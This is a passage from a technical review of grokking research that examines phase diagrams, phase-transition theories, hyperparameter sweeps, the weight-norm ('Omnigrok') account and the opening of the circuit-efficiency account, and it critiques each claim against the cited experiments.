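Liu and colleagues call the comprehension and grokking phases together the "Goldilocks zone", meaning a region of hyperparameters. In *Omnigrok*, the same phrase means a range of weight norms.

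The phase boundaries depend on the chosen thresholds. With a limit of 100,000 steps, the million-step run of Power and colleagues would count as memorization, because it had hardly begun to generalize by then. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), transformers learned modular addition and multiplication together. They reached 90% test accuracy on addition after about 13,000 steps with a weight decay of 1, and after about 98,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1. At 0.1, the spread between seeds was about 3,000 steps, so the same limit could put runs that differ only in their seed into different phases.

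The small test set can also affect the results. The addition diagrams use p = 10, with 45 pairs for training and 10 for testing, so a single test pair changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. The sums 0, 1, 17 and 18 each come from only one pair, and if that pair is in the test set, the decoder has no training example of its answer. By a simple count, at least one of these four pairs is in the test set in 56% of random splits, and the network can then get at most nine of the ten test pairs right, except by luck. The paper states the accuracy rule both as "at least 90%" and as "above 90%", and nine out of ten passes only under the first version.

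Other papers divide the phases differently. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) labels runs by their final accuracies, so its grokking region includes comprehension. It also adds a "forgetting" phase for networks that fit the training data and later lose the fit.

### The toy model, axis by axis

The training set in the addition diagrams contains 82% of the pairs, about twice the critical fraction. This is almost always enough to determine the line, so the differences within a diagram come from how the network trains rather than a shortage of data.

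One diagram varies the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder, each between 0.00001 and 0.01. A fast decoder with slow embeddings memorizes. The decoder has two hidden layers of 200 units and can assign the right outputs to almost any arrangement of ten embeddings. If it does so before the embeddings have moved far, the training loss falls close to zero, leaving little gradient to move them further. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalizes late because the decoder takes a long time to learn the answers. Comprehension appears where the embeddings learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

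Three more diagrams fix the embedding learning rate at 0.001 and vary the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. They cover addition as regression, addition as classification, and the permutation group S₃. In all three, a high decoder learning rate leads to memorization when weight decay is weak and to confusion when it is strong. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorization. The two axes interact because the shrinkage per step depends on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 10, the decay alone would halve the decoder's weights in about seven steps, which helps explain the confusion.

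Liu and colleagues conclude from the position of the grokking region that grokking is an undesirable phase caused by badly tuned hyperparameters. Each of these diagrams does contain settings at which the network learns the same data without the delay, so the task doesn't make the delay unavoidable. But the region's position is weak evidence for their conclusion. If the time to generalize changes smoothly from a few hundred steps in the comprehension region to more than 100,000 in the memorization region, it has to pass through the values in between, which count as grokking under the definitions. A strip of grokking would therefore lie between the two regions under almost any explanation of the delay.

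In an appendix, Liu and colleagues vary the decoder's learning rate together with each of three other settings. Small batches, which make each gradient noisier, led to grokking when the decoder learned slowly, while large batches led to comprehension. They compare this to growing crystals, which requires gradual cooling and no disturbance. Drawing the initial embeddings from a narrower range also favoured comprehension. They suggest that embeddings interact more when they are close together, as molecules do in ice, but in their own linear model the force between two sums grows with distance. The merging condition of Baek and colleagues fits this result better, because two embeddings satisfy it more easily when they start close together. Weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

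### A transformer and handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues made a similar diagram for the transformer whose embeddings form a circle on addition mod 53. It grokked when the embeddings and the decoder had the same optimizer settings. To follow the embeddings through training, they computed an effective dimension,

exp(−Σ σ_i log σ_i),

where σ_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal component. If n components share the variance equally, the result is n. Over 100 seeds, the effective dimension rose until the network generalized and then fell sharply. This fits the evidence that useful structure forms before it becomes visible in the leading components.

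Dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step, removed the delay. With a high dropout rate, the transformer generalized in fewer than 1,000 steps.

A moderate amount of weight decay on the decoder sped up generalization considerably in the transformer but did not help in the toy model. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the embedding dimension explains the difference. A decoder with 256-dimensional embeddings has many ways to tell the training pairs apart without using the circle, and weight decay pushes it towards simpler ones. With one-dimensional embeddings, the decoder has fewer such alternatives for weight decay to eliminate.

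Their equations for a linear decoder also suggest that decay has a cost. For two sums with the same answer at opposite positions r and −r, the decoder matrix A follows

dA/dt = −2η_A A(rrᵀ + γI),

where γ is the strength of the decay. Decay makes A shrink faster, so the spring-like force between the sums weakens sooner. Neither explanation has a direct test in the paper, and the two networks differ in task and architecture as well as in dimension.

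The paper also contains the first grokking experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To produce the delay, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a constant greater than 1. A three-layer MLP then fitted the training images quickly but improved on new ones much later. Their diagram varies the network's weight decay and the learning rate of its last layer, which stands in for the decoder. A run counts as generalizing once it reaches 60% validation accuracy, so "comprehension" here includes networks that misclassify up to 40% of the validation digits.

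The network ended in confusion when weight decay and learning rate were both high, and in memorization when both were low, with comprehension and grokking in between. The memorization result is hard to reconcile with the competition in the toy model, where a slow decoder should help the network generalize. Weight decay may explain the mismatch, since a low learning rate under AdamW also makes the last layer's weights shrink more slowly.

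### Phases in the physicist's sense

In physics, a phase transition is a point at which some average property of the system, the order parameter, behaves singularly as a control parameter such as temperature varies. A quick but smooth change does not qualify. The order parameter jumps at a first-order transition, such as boiling, and changes continuously but with a kink or similar singularity at a second-order one. Strictly speaking, such points exist only in the limit of infinitely large systems, because a finite sum of smooth functions is smooth.

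Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a transition of this kind. They trained networks by gradient descent with added noise until the weights settled into a stable probability distribution. In their first model, the target is a linear term plus a small cubic term, both computed from the input's projection onto a fixed direction w*. The order parameter is Φ = w·w*, the overlap of a hidden unit's input weights w with that direction. In the limit of large networks and data sets, its probability takes the form

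p(Φ) ∝ exp(−d·S(Φ)),

where d is the input dimension, so almost all units lie near the lowest points of S. One combination of settings controls the shape of S,

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN),

for n training examples, N hidden units, noise strength σ² and output weights whose size σ_a² determines.

Below a critical value of u, about 30.2 in Rubin and colleagues' example, the only minimum is at Φ = 0, and the hidden units fluctuate around it. At the critical value, minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become as low as the one at 0, and some units specialize by moving there. Rubin and colleagues compare these units to droplets in vapour. Each unit that specializes reduces the remaining error and therefore the pull on the others, so specialized and unspecialized units coexist over a range of u. With more data, all of them specialize. Ensembles of 200 trained networks began to learn the cubic term near a noise strength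 of 0.18, and the change became sharper as the researchers scaled the system up. Calculations for modular addition gave the same three stages.

Rubin and colleagues' theory describes the network at the end of training. Its control parameters are data, noise and width. Training time is not a variable, so the theory cannot predict how many steps separate fitting from generalizing. They also replace sums over training examples with integrals, and they acknowledge that this removes the difference between training and test performance. For modular addition, they add a sixth-power penalty on the weights to keep the problem solvable. Their result is good evidence that useful features can appear abruptly, but it does not explain why generalization comes later than fitting.

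Training time is the control parameter in the two models that Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved. In the simpler one, each example is a number. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε, and the model has to place a threshold b between them. Gradient descent moves b exponentially towards a final value b_∞, which depends on the training examples and the weight decay λ₂. If b starts too high, the training error vanishes when b passes m, the smallest positive training example, but the test error vanishes only when b passes ε. The delay between the two is

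t_G = ln[(m − b_∞)/(ε − b_∞)]/(1 + λ₂).

More data tend to bring m closer to ε and shorten the delay. As b_∞ approaches ε, the delay grows without limit, and if b_∞ is above ε, the test error never reaches zero. With two training examples per class, the probability of ending with zero test error is 1 − (1 + 2s)exp(−4s), where s = ε(1 + λ₂). This probability is 64% for s = 0.4 and 8% for s = 0.04, so whether the model generalizes depends partly on which examples it is trained on.

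Just before the test error reaches zero, it is proportional to the time remaining, so Žunkovič and Ilievski describe grokking as a second-order transition with a critical exponent of 1. In their second model, where the examples fill two D-dimensional balls, the exponent is (D + 1)/2. The transition is sharp because the data distribution has a hard edge, not because many parts interact, since the simpler model has only one adjustable parameter. The models' inputs are fixed and can be separated by a straight boundary, so there is no representation to learn. This second-order transition is compatible with the first-order transition found by Rubin and colleagues, because Žunkovič and Ilievski follow a single model through training while Rubin and colleagues compare fully trained networks.

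Liu and colleagues use control parameters in their diagrams, but they have no order parameter and do not test whether the boundaries sharpen in larger systems. The boundaries are contour lines of training time, which look sharp even where training time varies smoothly. Giving each setting a single label also hides variation between seeds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 weights on addition mod 10. The reported share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1. The paper gives ten seeds per setting, which cannot produce 27%, but the results clearly vary between runs with the same setting.

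Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested how grokking changes with system size, using the training fraction as the control parameter. They trained transformers on modular addition for many primes p, treating p as the system size. Their order parameter is the logarithm of the ratio between the variance in the five leading directions of the hidden representation and the variance in all others. At a true transition, curves of the Binder cumulant, a ratio of the order parameter's moments across seeds, should cross at the same training fraction for every p, and the fluctuations between seeds should keep growing with p. The curves crossed near 0.39 in the main sweep and 0.42 in a finer one with primes up to 397. Unlimited growth fitted the fluctuations clearly better than levelling off did. The tests did not resolve whether the transition is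 first- or second-order.

This supports describing the critical amount of data in terms of phases, although Bi and colleagues compared only one smooth alternative. The critical fraction near 0.4 is not universal, since Nanda and colleagues' network generalized with 30% of the pairs. The limit of 40,000 steps may also have cut off slower runs at small fractions. The test does not cover the learning-rate and weight-decay axes, or the boundary between comprehension and grokking.

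### A sweep over depth, architecture, activation and weight decay

Even without true phases, such grids can show which settings matter. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) varied four settings on addition mod 97, training on 20% of the pairs. They measured the delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy, usually with three to five seeds, and found that weight decay mattered most. The table shows their results for a four-layer MLP, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

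| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps | Decay × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3, training data not fitted | – | – |

Manir and Rupa describe a narrow "Goldilocks" range of weight decay. Its upper edge is abrupt. At twice the best value, the network failed to fit the training data within 60,000 steps. The lower edge probably reflects the limit of 400,000 training steps, because the delay before grokking is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay and would be about two million steps at 0.00001. The range is wide for the transformer, which grokked in every run at weight decays from 0.1 to 5, the highest value they tried.

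The sweep also limits the claim that grokking comes from poor tuning. Better weight decay values shortened the delay more than tenfold, but none of the settings tested at this training fraction removed it. The shortest delay listed is still 12,000 steps, far too long to count as comprehension.

The effects of depth and activation depended on weight decay. Two-layer MLPs grokked in four of five runs and four-layer ones in none, while eight-layer networks with residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and normalization grokked in three of five. Manir and Rupa suggest that the four-layer networks were stuck in a memorizing solution, but these runs have no recorded time for fitting the training data. In the activation experiment, which repeats the configuration, they instead attribute the failure to decay that prevented memorization, which Liu and colleagues would call confusion.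 A wider four-layer network with a quarter of the decay and a higher learning rate grokked in all five runs. In that setting, networks with the smooth activation function GELU generalized 4.3 times sooner than those with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With the stronger decay and narrower network, GELU never grokked and ReLU grokked in two of five runs.

The comparison of architectures is less certain. The transformer's mean delay was 1.11 times the MLP's at the initial settings and 1.90 times at the decay values that had looked best for each. The transformer averaged 50,800 steps both times, so the change came entirely from the MLP. The two architectures also used different optimizers, and Manir and Rupa acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of architecture and optimizer.

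Manir and Rupa also recorded the weight norm when each network generalized, as a root mean square over all weights. Across five networks of width 512, both transformers and MLPs, it averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. A narrower network generalized at 0.0695. The ReLU and GELU networks had almost the same norm, 0.0219 and 0.0225, although their delays were 180,000 and 26,000 steps. Manir and Rupa infer that networks of a given width generalize once the norm falls below a threshold, and that the activation function only changes how soon they reach it. But the ReLU run had half the weight decay of the GELU run. At equal decay, the GELU network's delay was 54,000 steps, which reduces the ratio between the two delays from 6.9 to 3.3.

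The evidence for a threshold is also thin, with only one run per configuration. In every run, the norm fell quickly and then levelled off, and the network generalized near the end of this decline. The norms recorded at that point would be similar even if generalization did not depend on reaching a particular value. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) point out that Manir and Rupa never held the norm fixed. When Truong's group held it fixed in their own networks, the networks still generalized above the supposed threshold, but took longer.

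## The weight-norm account

Manir and Rupa looked for a threshold weight norm below which a network generalizes, an idea that goes back to *Omnigrok*. In it, Liu and colleagues at first set aside the embeddings and consider only the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit a small training set in many ways that give wrong answers on new data. On this account, the delay in generalization is the time the norm then takes to shrink. Liu and colleagues call this mechanism "the cause" of grokking in the preprint's abstract and "a cause" in the conference version's abstract, but they keep the stronger wording in the conference version's main text.

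### An L and a U

The loss depends on both the norm and the direction of the weight vector. To plot it against the norm alone, Liu and colleagues fix the norm at w, look for the direction with the lowest training loss, and evaluate the network they find there. With θ for the weights,

θ*(w) = argmin L_train(θ) over all θ with ‖θ‖ = w.

The reduced training and test losses are L_train(θ*(w)) and L_test(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimizes the training loss at weight norm w. In practice, training alternates ordinary optimizer steps with rescaling the weights to the chosen norm. The paper treats the point where training settles as the minimum for that norm, but acknowledges that this is generally untrue when the loss has several valleys.

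Because the search uses only the training data, the reduced test loss is the test loss of the solution that training finds at a given norm. Solutions with lower test loss may exist at the same norm.

The reduced training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the weight norm. It starts high, because a network with very small weights cannot fit the data, then falls and stays near zero at every larger norm. The reduced test loss is U-shaped. It falls from a high value to a minimum at some norm w_c, then rises again. The range of norms around w_c is this paper's Goldilocks zone. Both losses are high below this zone, but only the test loss is high above it. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch between the two curves the LU mechanism.

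A network that starts well above the zone quickly finds weights that fit the training data. The training loss is then almost flat, so only weight decay or some weaker, implicit form of regularization moves the norm, and test accuracy rises when the norm reaches the zone. A network that starts below the zone can generalize early, because its weights have to grow to fit the data and it enters the zone on the way. Standard initialization usually gives a norm no larger than w_c, which is how Liu and colleagues explain why grokking is rare in ordinary training.

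They describe the U as "empirically common rather than provably universal". Test loss plotted against the number of weights can fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent. They note that, at least in linear regression, the same results form a single U when plotted against the weight norm.

### The original Goldilocks zone

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues gave the same name to a region of hyperparameters rather than a range of norms. The phrase comes from Fort and Scherlis's *The Goldilocks zone* (2018), where it refers to a thick, hollow shell in the space of possible weights. *Omnigrok* credits them with showing that generalization is better inside this shell than outside it, though their paper is mainly about the curvature of the loss where training starts.

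Fort and Scherlis computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, at random points at different distances from the origin. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves in different directions. The Goldilocks zone is the region where the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, is well above 1, so the loss curves upward in almost every randomly chosen direction. They found that this region forms a shell for fully connected networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Standard initialization places the weights well within this shell.

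The shell has an inner edge because a random network with small weights gives all ten classes about the same probability, which keeps the cross-entropy loss near log 10, or 2.3. As the weights grow, the logits of a ReLU network with n layers increase as the nth power of the norm, so confident wrong answers add more and more to the loss. The loss of these untrained networks therefore rises with the norm, whereas the reduced training loss in *Omnigrok*, which describes trained networks, is flat at large norms.

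The curvature measure was uncorrelated with accuracy, and Fort and Scherlis took it as a sign of a good starting point for training, not of a good final one. Their closest result to the U comes from experiments that confined training to random surfaces with few dimensions. When they also held the norm fixed, validation accuracy was good near the standard norm and poor on both sides. But a network whose weights can move in only a few directions may fail to fit even its training data, so poor accuracy at a large norm is not necessarily overfitting. Fort and Scherlis did conjecture that the shell also contains many suitable final points, because training that started inside the hollow moved the weights outward into the shell.

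Later work weakened the link between this zone and the norm. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024) studied homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying all weights by α multiplies the logits by α^L, where L is the number of layers. Dividing the scaled logits by a "temperature" of α^L before the softmax restores the original probabilities and the original value of the curvature measure, so the zone can be recreated at any norm. The zone is also a poor predictor of which networks will train. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, it extends from α = 1 to α = 18, but the network never did better than chance on CIFAR-10 with α above 1.8, whatever the learning rate.

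So Fort and Scherlis's work does not establish the U, and *Omnigrok* has to rely on its own experiments for it.

### How long the shrinking takes

Suppose that the network has fitted its training data at norm w₀ and that the gradient of the training loss is now negligible. Only weight decay γ still acts on the norm, so

dw/dt = −γw, with the solution w(t) = w₀ exp(−γt).

Setting w(t) equal to w_c gives the time at which the network generalizes:

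t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, so with decoupled decay the delay is approximately ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ) steps. Halving the decay γ doubles the delay. The starting norm w₀ matters less because it enters through a logarithm, so each doubling of it adds the same number of steps.

Liu and colleagues first tested this on a regression task in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is an MLP with five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. The student has the same architecture but starts with different random weights. The training and test sets each contain 100 random inputs, with the teacher's outputs as targets. The student therefore has about 11,000 parameters to fit only 500 target values in the training set.

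The reduced test loss was lowest near the standard norm, α = 1, and the reduced training loss was close to zero at that norm and above. The setup partly determines where the minimum falls. The teacher has standard weights and answers every input correctly, so a perfect student exists at about that norm.

Liu and colleagues then trained students for 100,000 steps without holding the norm fixed. Those that started at half the standard norm generalized quickly at every weight decay tried (0, 0.03 and 1). Those that started at twice the standard norm never generalized without decay, generalized late at a decay of 0.03, and generalized much sooner at a decay of 1.

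With the paper's learning rate of 0.0003, and assuming that the norm has to fall by half, the formula predicts 0.693/(0.0003 × 0.03), or about 77,000 steps, for the run with a decay of 0.03, and about 2,300 steps for the run with a decay of 1. The first number fits within the 100,000 steps of the slow run. In a finer sweep between these two decay values, the number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay, as the formula predicts, while the number of steps to 95% training accuracy did not depend on it.

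This arithmetic assumes decoupled decay, although the paper names Adam rather than AdamW for this task. If the decay had been applied as a penalty under ordinary Adam, the optimizer's rescaling would have largely cancelled γ once the loss gradient was negligible, so the delay would hardly have depended on the decay. The inverse proportionality therefore suggests that the decay was decoupled.

### Images, reviews and molecules

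Liu and colleagues next looked for grokking on more ordinary tasks, using small training sets and enlarged initial weights.

| Task | Network | Training examples | Scale α | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | three-layer MLP | 1,000 | 9 | varied | steps to 70% test accuracy inversely proportional to decay, between about 0.1 and 1 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDb) | two-layer LSTM, which reads a text word by word | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | fitted within 100 steps, began to generalize around step 1,000 |
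| Polarizability of molecules (QM9) | graph convolutional network, which works on atoms and their bonds | 200 | 3 | 0 | test loss fell sharply around step 10,000 |

For MNIST, they computed the reduced errors across many norms and training-set sizes. At the standard norm, both training and test error were low, so generalization was not delayed. Raising the norm left the training error low but raised the test error. Adding data at that larger norm lowered the test error again, because the range of norms at which the network generalizes widens as the training set grows. On a map of norm against data, the lines of equal test error are shaped like a thumb, and its tip marks the smallest training set from which the network can generalize at any norm. The effective theory gives a critical amount of data only for tasks whose ideal embeddings are known. This procedure works for any supervised task,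 but it requires training a network at every point of the map and explains less about what determines the limit.

On MNIST, the inverse relation between delay and decay broke down at both extremes of decay. Very strong decay interfered with training, and with very weak decay the networks generalized sooner than the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues suspect implicit regularization, a tendency of training itself to favour some solutions. Another experiment used a decay of 0.005 and varied the training-set size. At the paper's learning rate of 0.001, decay alone would shrink the norm by only 39% in 100,000 steps, yet networks with enough data reached the required 60% accuracy within that limit. Either the wider zone made a small reduction sufficient, or something besides decay contributed. These MNIST results all use squared loss, and the effects were milder with cross-entropy.

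The IMDb result is weaker because test accuracy rose less sharply than on MNIST or modular addition, and because the comparison changes both the initial weight scale and the weight decay. The network with standard weights, which generalized early, had no weight decay, while the one with enlarged weights had a decay of 1. The timing is at least plausible, since with decoupled decay and the paper's learning rate of 0.001, the norm would have fallen from 6 to about 2.2 times the standard value by step 1,000, when generalization began.

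The molecule experiment used no weight decay, so the formula gives an infinite delay. A network with standard weights showed no grokking, which supports a role for the initial scale. But the experiment fits the account only if something other than weight decay reduced the norm. Liu and colleagues infer that implicit regularization did this because the network generalized, which is close to circular reasoning. The million-step run of Power and colleagues also used no weight decay and poses the same problem.

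With larger training sets of reviews and molecules, the reduced training loss was also U-shaped, and the mismatch that produces grokking disappeared. In principle this loss should never increase with the norm, and Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to optimization problems at very large weights. The right-hand side of these curves therefore partly reflects how well the optimizer works at each norm.

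### On modular addition, the norm rises first

Modular addition does not fit the simple version of the account, because networks grok on it with standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues trained Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer at fixed norms between 0.1 and 4 times the standard value, and again found an L-shaped curve for training loss and a U-shaped curve for test loss. The critical training fraction was about 0.25. In unconstrained training, however, the norm started at its standard value, rose while the network memorized, peaked during overfitting, and fell below its initial value when the network generalized.

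Fitting the data makes the network's weights too large, so the mismatch does not come from initialization alone. The w₀ in the formula should therefore be the weight norm after memorization, which the experimenter does not choose.

With 30% of the pairs used for training, the time to perfect test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude, as predicted. The relation held for each of four random seeds, although some seeds were consistently slower than others. Manir and Rupa's sweep over MLPs later gave nearly the same relation.

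The absolute times do not fit the formula, however. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, about 8,000 steps passed between memorization and the drop in test loss. Decay alone would have divided the norm by about 3,000 (e⁸) over that period. The actual decline is far smaller, so the gradient of the training loss must have counteracted the decay for most of the plateau. The formula's assumption that this gradient is negligible fails on the best-known grokking task. An explanation of the delay therefore has to include what the network is doing while the gradient counteracts the decay.

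### Adding the representation

Liu and colleagues return at this point to the toy model of the earlier theory, Dec(E_a + E_b), which adds the numbers 0 to 9. They place the embeddings R by hand somewhere between a random arrangement and a perfect line:

R = m·R_random + (1 − m)·R_linear.

They call m the messiness of the representation. At m = 0 the number k lies at position k, and at m = 1 the positions are random draws from a normal distribution. For each combination of m and w, they trained only the decoder, at fixed norm, and recorded the reduced losses, which form a landscape over m and w.

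Random embeddings require larger decoder weights than evenly spaced ones. With evenly spaced embeddings, the decoder receives only 19 different inputs, one for each possible sum, while with random embeddings it receives 55, one for each pair. A weight norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for evenly spaced ones, which Liu and colleagues use to explain why a standard initialization can lead to grokking on such tasks.

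The size of this effect is uncertain, because the two arrangements also differ in spread. As defined above, the positions 0 to 9 have a standard deviation of 2.9, while the random positions have a standard deviation of about 1. Inputs that are further apart are easier to separate with small weights, whether or not they are in order.

The landscape has a region of small norms, where the training loss is high, and a region of large norms, where it is near zero. The boundary between them slopes because a messier representation needs a larger norm to fit the data. In the large-norm region, the training loss barely depends on m, but the test loss depends on it strongly.

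A typical run passes through five points. It starts at A and moves quickly downhill to B, and its momentum may carry it on to C, inside the region of near-zero training loss. There the gradients vanish and the embeddings stop moving, while weight decay lowers the decoder's norm according to

d(ln w)/dt = −η_D γ,

where η_D is the decoder's learning rate. On a logarithmic scale, the norm falls at the constant speed v = η_D γ until the run reaches the boundary at D. Beyond the boundary the training loss rises, and its gradient pushes towards a larger norm and a smaller m. This push prevents the norm from falling straight on. The run instead slides along the boundary to E, where the representation is tidy and the network generalizes.

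The time from C to E follows from the geometry. Let L be the horizontal distance between the two points, measured in ln w, let h be the vertical distance, measured in m, and let θ be the angle between the boundary and the horizontal axis. The slide along the boundary has length h/sin θ and covers a horizontal distance of h cot θ. That leaves L − h cot θ for the first leg, at speed v. On the boundary, the gradient cancels the part of the decay's push that is perpendicular to it, so the remaining speed is v cos θ. The total is

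t = (L − h cot θ)/v + (h/sin θ)/(v cos θ).

The h terms combine to h(1 − cos²θ)/(v sin θ cos θ), which is h tan θ/v, and therefore

t = (L + h tan θ)/(η_D γ).

If the representation does not need to change, h is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The second term can explain the long plateau on modular addition, during which the norm falls much less than it would under weight decay alone. But Liu and colleagues derived the term on the toy model, and h and θ have not been measured for the transformer, so the explanation can't yet be tested there.

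The formula assumes that embeddings and decoder have the same learning rate. If we repeat the calculation with a separate rate η_R for the embeddings, the result is

t = L/(η_D γ) + κ h tan θ/(η_R γ),

where κ depends on the norm at the boundary and the paper's simpler geometry sets it to 1. Slow embeddings then lengthen the delay, just as they do in the effective theory. The two theories differ on what drives the embeddings. In the effective theory, the training loss itself pulls them into line, in a time 1/(λ₃η) that does not involve weight decay. Here the training loss has almost no pull until decay forces the network against the boundary, so both parts of the delay grow as 1/γ.

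The decay sweep on the transformer clearly favours the second picture for that network, but the evidence from the toy model is less favourable. In the earlier paper, Liu and colleagues found that moderate decay on the toy model's decoder did not help, and that a faster decoder tended to memorize. The new formula predicts that both should speed up generalization. *Omnigrok* cites the earlier results as agreeing with its formula, but they agree only in part.

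The landscape also gives a reason why training-set size matters. When the network trains on all 55 pairs, the boundary slopes less steeply than with 45, so tan θ and the delay are smaller. With 35 or 25 pairs, the boundary does not lead to the generalizing solution, and the network should never reach it. This places the critical amount of data between 64% and 82% of the pairs, well above the roughly 40% at which the effective theory predicts that a line will form in the same task. The higher figure could be right, since a decoder also needs an example of each answer, but it comes from four training-set sizes and a single line between two representations, whereas real embeddings can move in other directions.

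Liu and colleagues drew the same kind of landscape for MNIST with the full training set. At one extreme, they replaced each image with one in which every pixel had the value of the digit, so an image of a 2 consisted entirely of twos. Neither loss changed much between these images and the raw ones. The raw pixels are therefore a good enough representation for decent accuracy, and a network doesn't need to find a better one first. On arithmetic, the representation makes the difference between guessing and perfect accuracy, and Liu and colleagues attribute the much more dramatic delay there to this.

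### Training at a constant norm

If the network groks because its norm grows too large, preventing the growth should remove the delay. Liu and colleagues tested this on addition mod 113. They scaled the initial weights to 0.8 times their standard size and rescaled them after every step to keep the norm constant. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

The constraint keeps the network out of the region of the landscape where it can fit the training data with a messy representation. The network can then lower the training loss only by improving the embeddings, and the norm does not have to decline slowly first. The experiment is the paper's most direct evidence because it changes the norm instead of only recording it. It does not establish a threshold, since it reports one reduced norm on one task, and the fixed-norm runs of Truong and colleagues are evidence against a threshold.

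Readers discussed this result online soon after the preprint appeared. One thought that "just fix your weight norm" sounded too simple to work on all tasks. One of the authors agreed, and did not expect the trick to matter much for large language models. Another reader noted that plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis, as the paper does, makes grokking look more sudden than it is.

A more basic objection was that the norm is a poor way to explain generalization because it can change while the network's function stays the same. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by a positive number β and divide those of the next by β without changing any output. If both layers have norm 1 and β is 3, the combined norm rises from 1.4 to 3.0. A network that generalizes can therefore have almost any norm above some minimum, so no range of norms can be necessary for generalization.

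The author agreed that the relationship is imperfect and said the claim is better understood as one about density. If one multiplies all the standard initial weights by the same factor and trains at the resulting norm, the optimizer tends to find solutions that don't generalize when the norm is large, although solutions that do generalize exist there. This fits the definition of the reduced test loss, and it means that the U depends jointly on the task, the initialization and the optimizer. He added that the gap between training and test performance often appears only with small training sets, and that he did not yet understand why.

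Another reader suggested that the important quantity is the size of the network's outputs. Multiplying all weights of a ReLU network by α multiplies its output by α^L (ignoring biases), so the three-layer MNIST network at α = 9 starts with outputs about 700 times too large. A fixed norm also stops the network from lowering its cross-entropy loss just by scaling up its logits, which would not correct wrong answers on new data. Someone objected that any fixed norm would then work, whereas the paper finds a best one. But a larger fixed norm also allows larger logits, so the choice of norm could still matter.

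The temperature result of Vysogorets and colleagues supports this reading for homogeneous networks trained by plain gradient descent. If the initial weights are multiplied by α, the temperature by α^L and the learning rate by α², the network follows the same path as the original, scaled up by α. The two networks make identical predictions at every step, so they generalize equally well and equally soon, however large α is. Enlarging the initialization of such a network therefore changes the logit scale and the effective step size, both of which can be corrected without changing the norm.

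Without that correction, a large norm does have roughly the effect that *Omnigrok* describes. Vysogorets and colleagues trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with initial weights 1,000 times the usual size and no weight decay. The network fitted the training set completely, but its test accuracy levelled off at 75%, ten percentage points lower than when the same network started from standard weights. They interpret this as lazy training.

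## The circuit-efficiency account

The weight-norm account gives no general reason why the solutions a network finds at small weight norms should generalize better. Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that weight decay favours generalizing because, with enough training data, it produces larger logits than memorizing does with the same weight norm.

### Two circuits and three conditions

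Varma and colleagues use "circuit" loosely for any mechanism in the network that turns inputs into logits. For modular addition, the generalizing circuit is the set of circles that Nanda and colleagues described. How the memorizing circuit works is unknown, so Varma and colleagues subtract the circles' contribution from the logits and count the rest as memorization.

A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. Cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the logits up after training accuracy reaches 100%, but larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Training settles where these two effects balance. If two circuits give the same training answers but one is more efficient, strengthening it and weakening the other by the same amount leaves the training logits unchanged and reduces the penalty on the weights. Training can therefore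 replace the less efficient circuit with the more efficient one long after the network has fitted the data.

Grokking then requires both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that is more efficient but that the network learns more slowly.

Varma and colleagues used a small simulation to check that these conditions are sufficient. Each circuit is a fixed table of answers multiplied by an adjustable strength w. Both tables are right on the training data, but the memorizing table gives confident wrong answers on the test data. A circuit of strength w has norm w^(1/κ)·P, where P is its norm at strength 1 and κ describes how quickly outputs grow with the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, κ is the number of layers. Varma and colleagues set κ to 1.2 and P to 1 for the generalizing circuit and 2 for the memorizing one. They made each strength the product of two trainable factors,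 so that each factor grows at a rate proportional to the other. The factors started at 0 and 0.005 for the generalizing circuit and at 0 and 1 for the memorizing one.

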